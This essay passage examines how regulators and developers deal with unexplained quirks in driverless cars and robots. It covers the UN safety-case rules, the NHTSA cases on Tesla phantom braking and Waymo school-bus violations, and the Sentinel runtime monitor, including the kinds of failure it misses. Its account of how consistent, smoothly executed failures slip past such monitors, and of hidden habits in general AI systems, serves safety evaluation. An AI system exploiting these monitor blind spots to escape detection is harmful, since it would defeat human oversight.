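New international rules require more evidence before a driverless car goes on sale. In June 2026 countries voted for identical requirements under two UN agreements, and CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. Countries in the older agreement accept one another's approvals. The US, Canada and China belong only to the newer agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the newer agreement decides whether to adopt all or part of the rules, and must explain in writing if it can't. The older agreement's version, Regulation 185, was still a draft in July, when a United Nations notice (2026) gave countries six months to object.

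The UN rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to have audited safety processes, test their systems credibly, monitor them in service and store driving data, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Manufacturers must also provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the central document, the safety case, as a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The rules rely more on these processes than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

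A manufacturer could make a good safety case for a car with an unexplained quirk by showing that the quirk is rare and does little harm. The rules come closest to requiring the manufacturer to find a cause when a car crashes during testing. A proposed clarification from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), states that the manufacturer must then analyse the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the causes. This requirement would not cover a car that braked for shadows during testing but hit nothing.

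Under the European Union's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles, manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in relevant scenarios throughout its life, and report data from its use to the authorities. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that the UN rules include emergency recovery plans for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK has endorsed the UN's global regulation, but that doesn't settle what British law will require.

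Governments may ask for more explanation later. Japan has gathered views on "end-to-end" driving, in which one trained network handles most of the steps from sensor input to steering. GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments and companies agreed that explainability and root cause analysis are important, but thought Regulation 185 was generally suitable for these systems. Japan wants to discuss whether to amend the regulation or its guidance.

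The usefulness of a safety case depends on how well it is checked. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" if NHTSA adopted them without independent assessment. It also wants companies to report how far their cars drive and whether remote staff were involved in an incident.

### Is it enough that the behaviour does little harm?

NHTSA closed the Tesla investigation without naming a cause, citing a low demonstrated hazard. There is a good argument for accepting this, because doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Patients mainly needed to know whether it worked and what harm it did.

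Outcomes can also be used to estimate the danger. If an event has a probability p of causing a crash, the chance of no crashes in n independent events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when p is more than about 3/n. NHTSA identified no crashes in about 25,900 reports of phantom braking. If the reports were independent and would have included any crashes, the risk was probably below one in 8,600 per reported event. This estimate doesn't require knowing whether shadows caused the braking.

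Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that Waymo said it had identified the software issue and repaired its cars. The company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, promised to keep analysing the cars' performance and make any necessary fixes. When NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026, Waymo relied on outcomes in its reply, chiefly that it had received no school-bus citations since March.

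After what he counted as two failed fixes for Waymo's school-bus violations, Koopman asked how anyone can be confident when a company announces that a problem is fixed, and what other serious hazards Waymo might have missed. A count of violations isn't enough to identify their cause, and different causes would point to different hazards. If Waymo's cars misjudge what stationary vehicles are about to do, they might also misjudge a refuse lorry. If they have trouble with flashing lights, a railway crossing could be more dangerous.

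The comparison with medicine also has a weakness, because driving software changes every few weeks while the drug in an aspirin tablet stays the same. Koopman argues that if the violations were new in autumn 2025, Waymo's earlier miles were driven with different software and did not predict how safe the cars would be around school buses. In its recall report, Waymo traced the behaviour to its August 2025 release, which supports his argument.

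Developers can partly solve the problem of unexplained quirks by testing every release in the same situations. They don't need to fully explain a quirk, but they do need to know what triggers it, or they may leave out the situations that matter.

It can also be hard to agree on outcomes. According to Koopman, Waymo maintains that its cars were always better than human drivers around school buses, while he cites a rough estimate that they are perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require knowing how often each group encounters a stopped bus. Waymo has not published how many its cars have encountered since March, but if they had encountered 30,000 without a violation, their violation rate would probably be below one in 10,000.

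Insisting on a cause can also mislead people. Waymo had an unusually specific explanation in December 2025, but the violations continued. A convincing but incomplete explanation may be worse than none if it stops people looking for other causes.

Another objection came from a reader who commented on Koopman's article, asking whether it might be worth accepting that driverless cars are less safe in a few rare situations if they prevent many deaths overall. This is a strong argument against taking every car off the road until engineers understand every fault, but a weaker one against keeping cars away from school buses for a few hours a day, as the Austin district requested. Koopman suggests something like the points system for human drivers, under which regulators could suspend a fleet or restrict where it drives after repeated violations, without waiting to learn the cause.

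NHTSA closed the Tesla investigation without identifying a cause, but it opened the Waymo recall query partly "to identify the cause(s)" of the incidents after the hotfix. The difference is reasonable, because a driver can override phantom braking by pressing the accelerator, whereas a child stepping out from behind a bus may have no time to react. When a quirk does little harm, a long record of harmless events is a good enough reason to close the case, even if nobody knows whether the quirk has gone. But I want the company to know at least what triggers a quirk that could kill someone before calling it fixed.

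### Monitors that raise an alarm without a reason

Companies can also use a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm when a policy seems to be failing while the robot is working, so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. The monitor doesn't explain why the policy is failing. Agia describes a monitor called Sentinel, which runs two checks in parallel.

The first looks for erratic plans. Many robot policies plan h steps ahead, carry out the first k steps and then plan again, so two consecutive plans overlap for h − k steps. Sentinel samples a batch of possible plans each time and measures how much the old and new batches differ where they overlap. It adds up the differences during a run:

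η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

Here Dᵢ is the difference between one pair of consecutive batches. If a policy keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, η grows quickly.

To set the alarm threshold, developers calculate η for a set of successful runs and choose a value that 95% of them stay below. With enough runs in the set, at most about 5% of similar successful runs should trigger a false alarm. Ten runs, the number Agia used for a real robot, are too few to guarantee this, because an eleventh run of the same kind would have a one-in-eleven chance (about 9%) of scoring higher than all the others.

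The second check uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to detect whether the robot is failing. The model receives a description of the task, the video so far, the time elapsed and the time limit. In Agia's tests, GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough to detect that a robot has stalled.

The table shows how well the checks worked when two simulated robots closed a box and when a real robot pushed a chair. The chair test had ten failed runs and ten successful ones.

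| Task | Result | Plan check | Video check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | Failures detected | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Closing a box | Successes with no false alarm | 94% | 91% | 87% |
| Pushing a chair | Failures detected | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Pushing a chair | Successes with no false alarm | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The plan check did much worse when a policy failed while sticking to a consistent plan. In simulated tests made up mainly of such failures, it detected only 44%. Adding the video check raised this to 93% but also caused more false alarms.

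Sentinel would probably miss the warehouse robot's veer. If the policy plans to swing left and then does so, consecutive plans agree and η stays low. The robot also gets through the doorway, so it would pass the video check for progress. Some of the successful runs used to set the threshold might also contain veers. A Waymo car that drove smoothly past a school bus could pass both checks for the same reasons, unless the video model's instructions included the law on passing school buses.

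Looking for unfamiliar scenes wouldn't solve this. In the box-closing test, one rival monitor compared the policy's internal representation of each scene with those from earlier successful runs. It raised a false alarm in every successful run with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. It would probably also miss a quirk that occurs in familiar surroundings.

Counting a particular behaviour works better for consistent quirks. Waymo's engineers could find the school-bus problem this way without knowing its cause, but only because they were counting that behaviour. Sentinel can detect some failures that nobody has thought to count. However, Agia acknowledges that it may not cover every kind of failure and that it detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them.

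### What about more general systems?

Developers of the warehouse robot can list most of the situations it will meet, because it only carries boxes down corridors. No one can do this for a robot that accepts any written instruction, or for a general-purpose AI model, so a habit with a rare trigger could go unseen in such a system for a long time. Complete explanations of these systems also look unlikely soon. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to produce them, as Lindsey announced.

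A visible, harmless quirk shows that training can instil behaviour that nobody chose. It doesn't show that the same system has harmful habits, or how many habits remain hidden. People tend to find quirks that are conspicuous, like a lopsided walk, or damaging, so any list of known cases under-represents quirks that are neither in ordinary use. KataGo's mistake with rings of stones went unnoticed until researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses. That discovery shows that a strong system can have a serious hidden weakness, but not that most strong systems do.

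Developers could get a rough estimate of how many quirks they have missed by asking two teams to search the same system independently. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one team finds 20 quirks, the other finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so they have missed about five. The calculation assumes that every quirk is equally easy to find. Quirks with rare triggers are harder to find, and both teams are likely to miss the same ones, so the true number would probably be higher.
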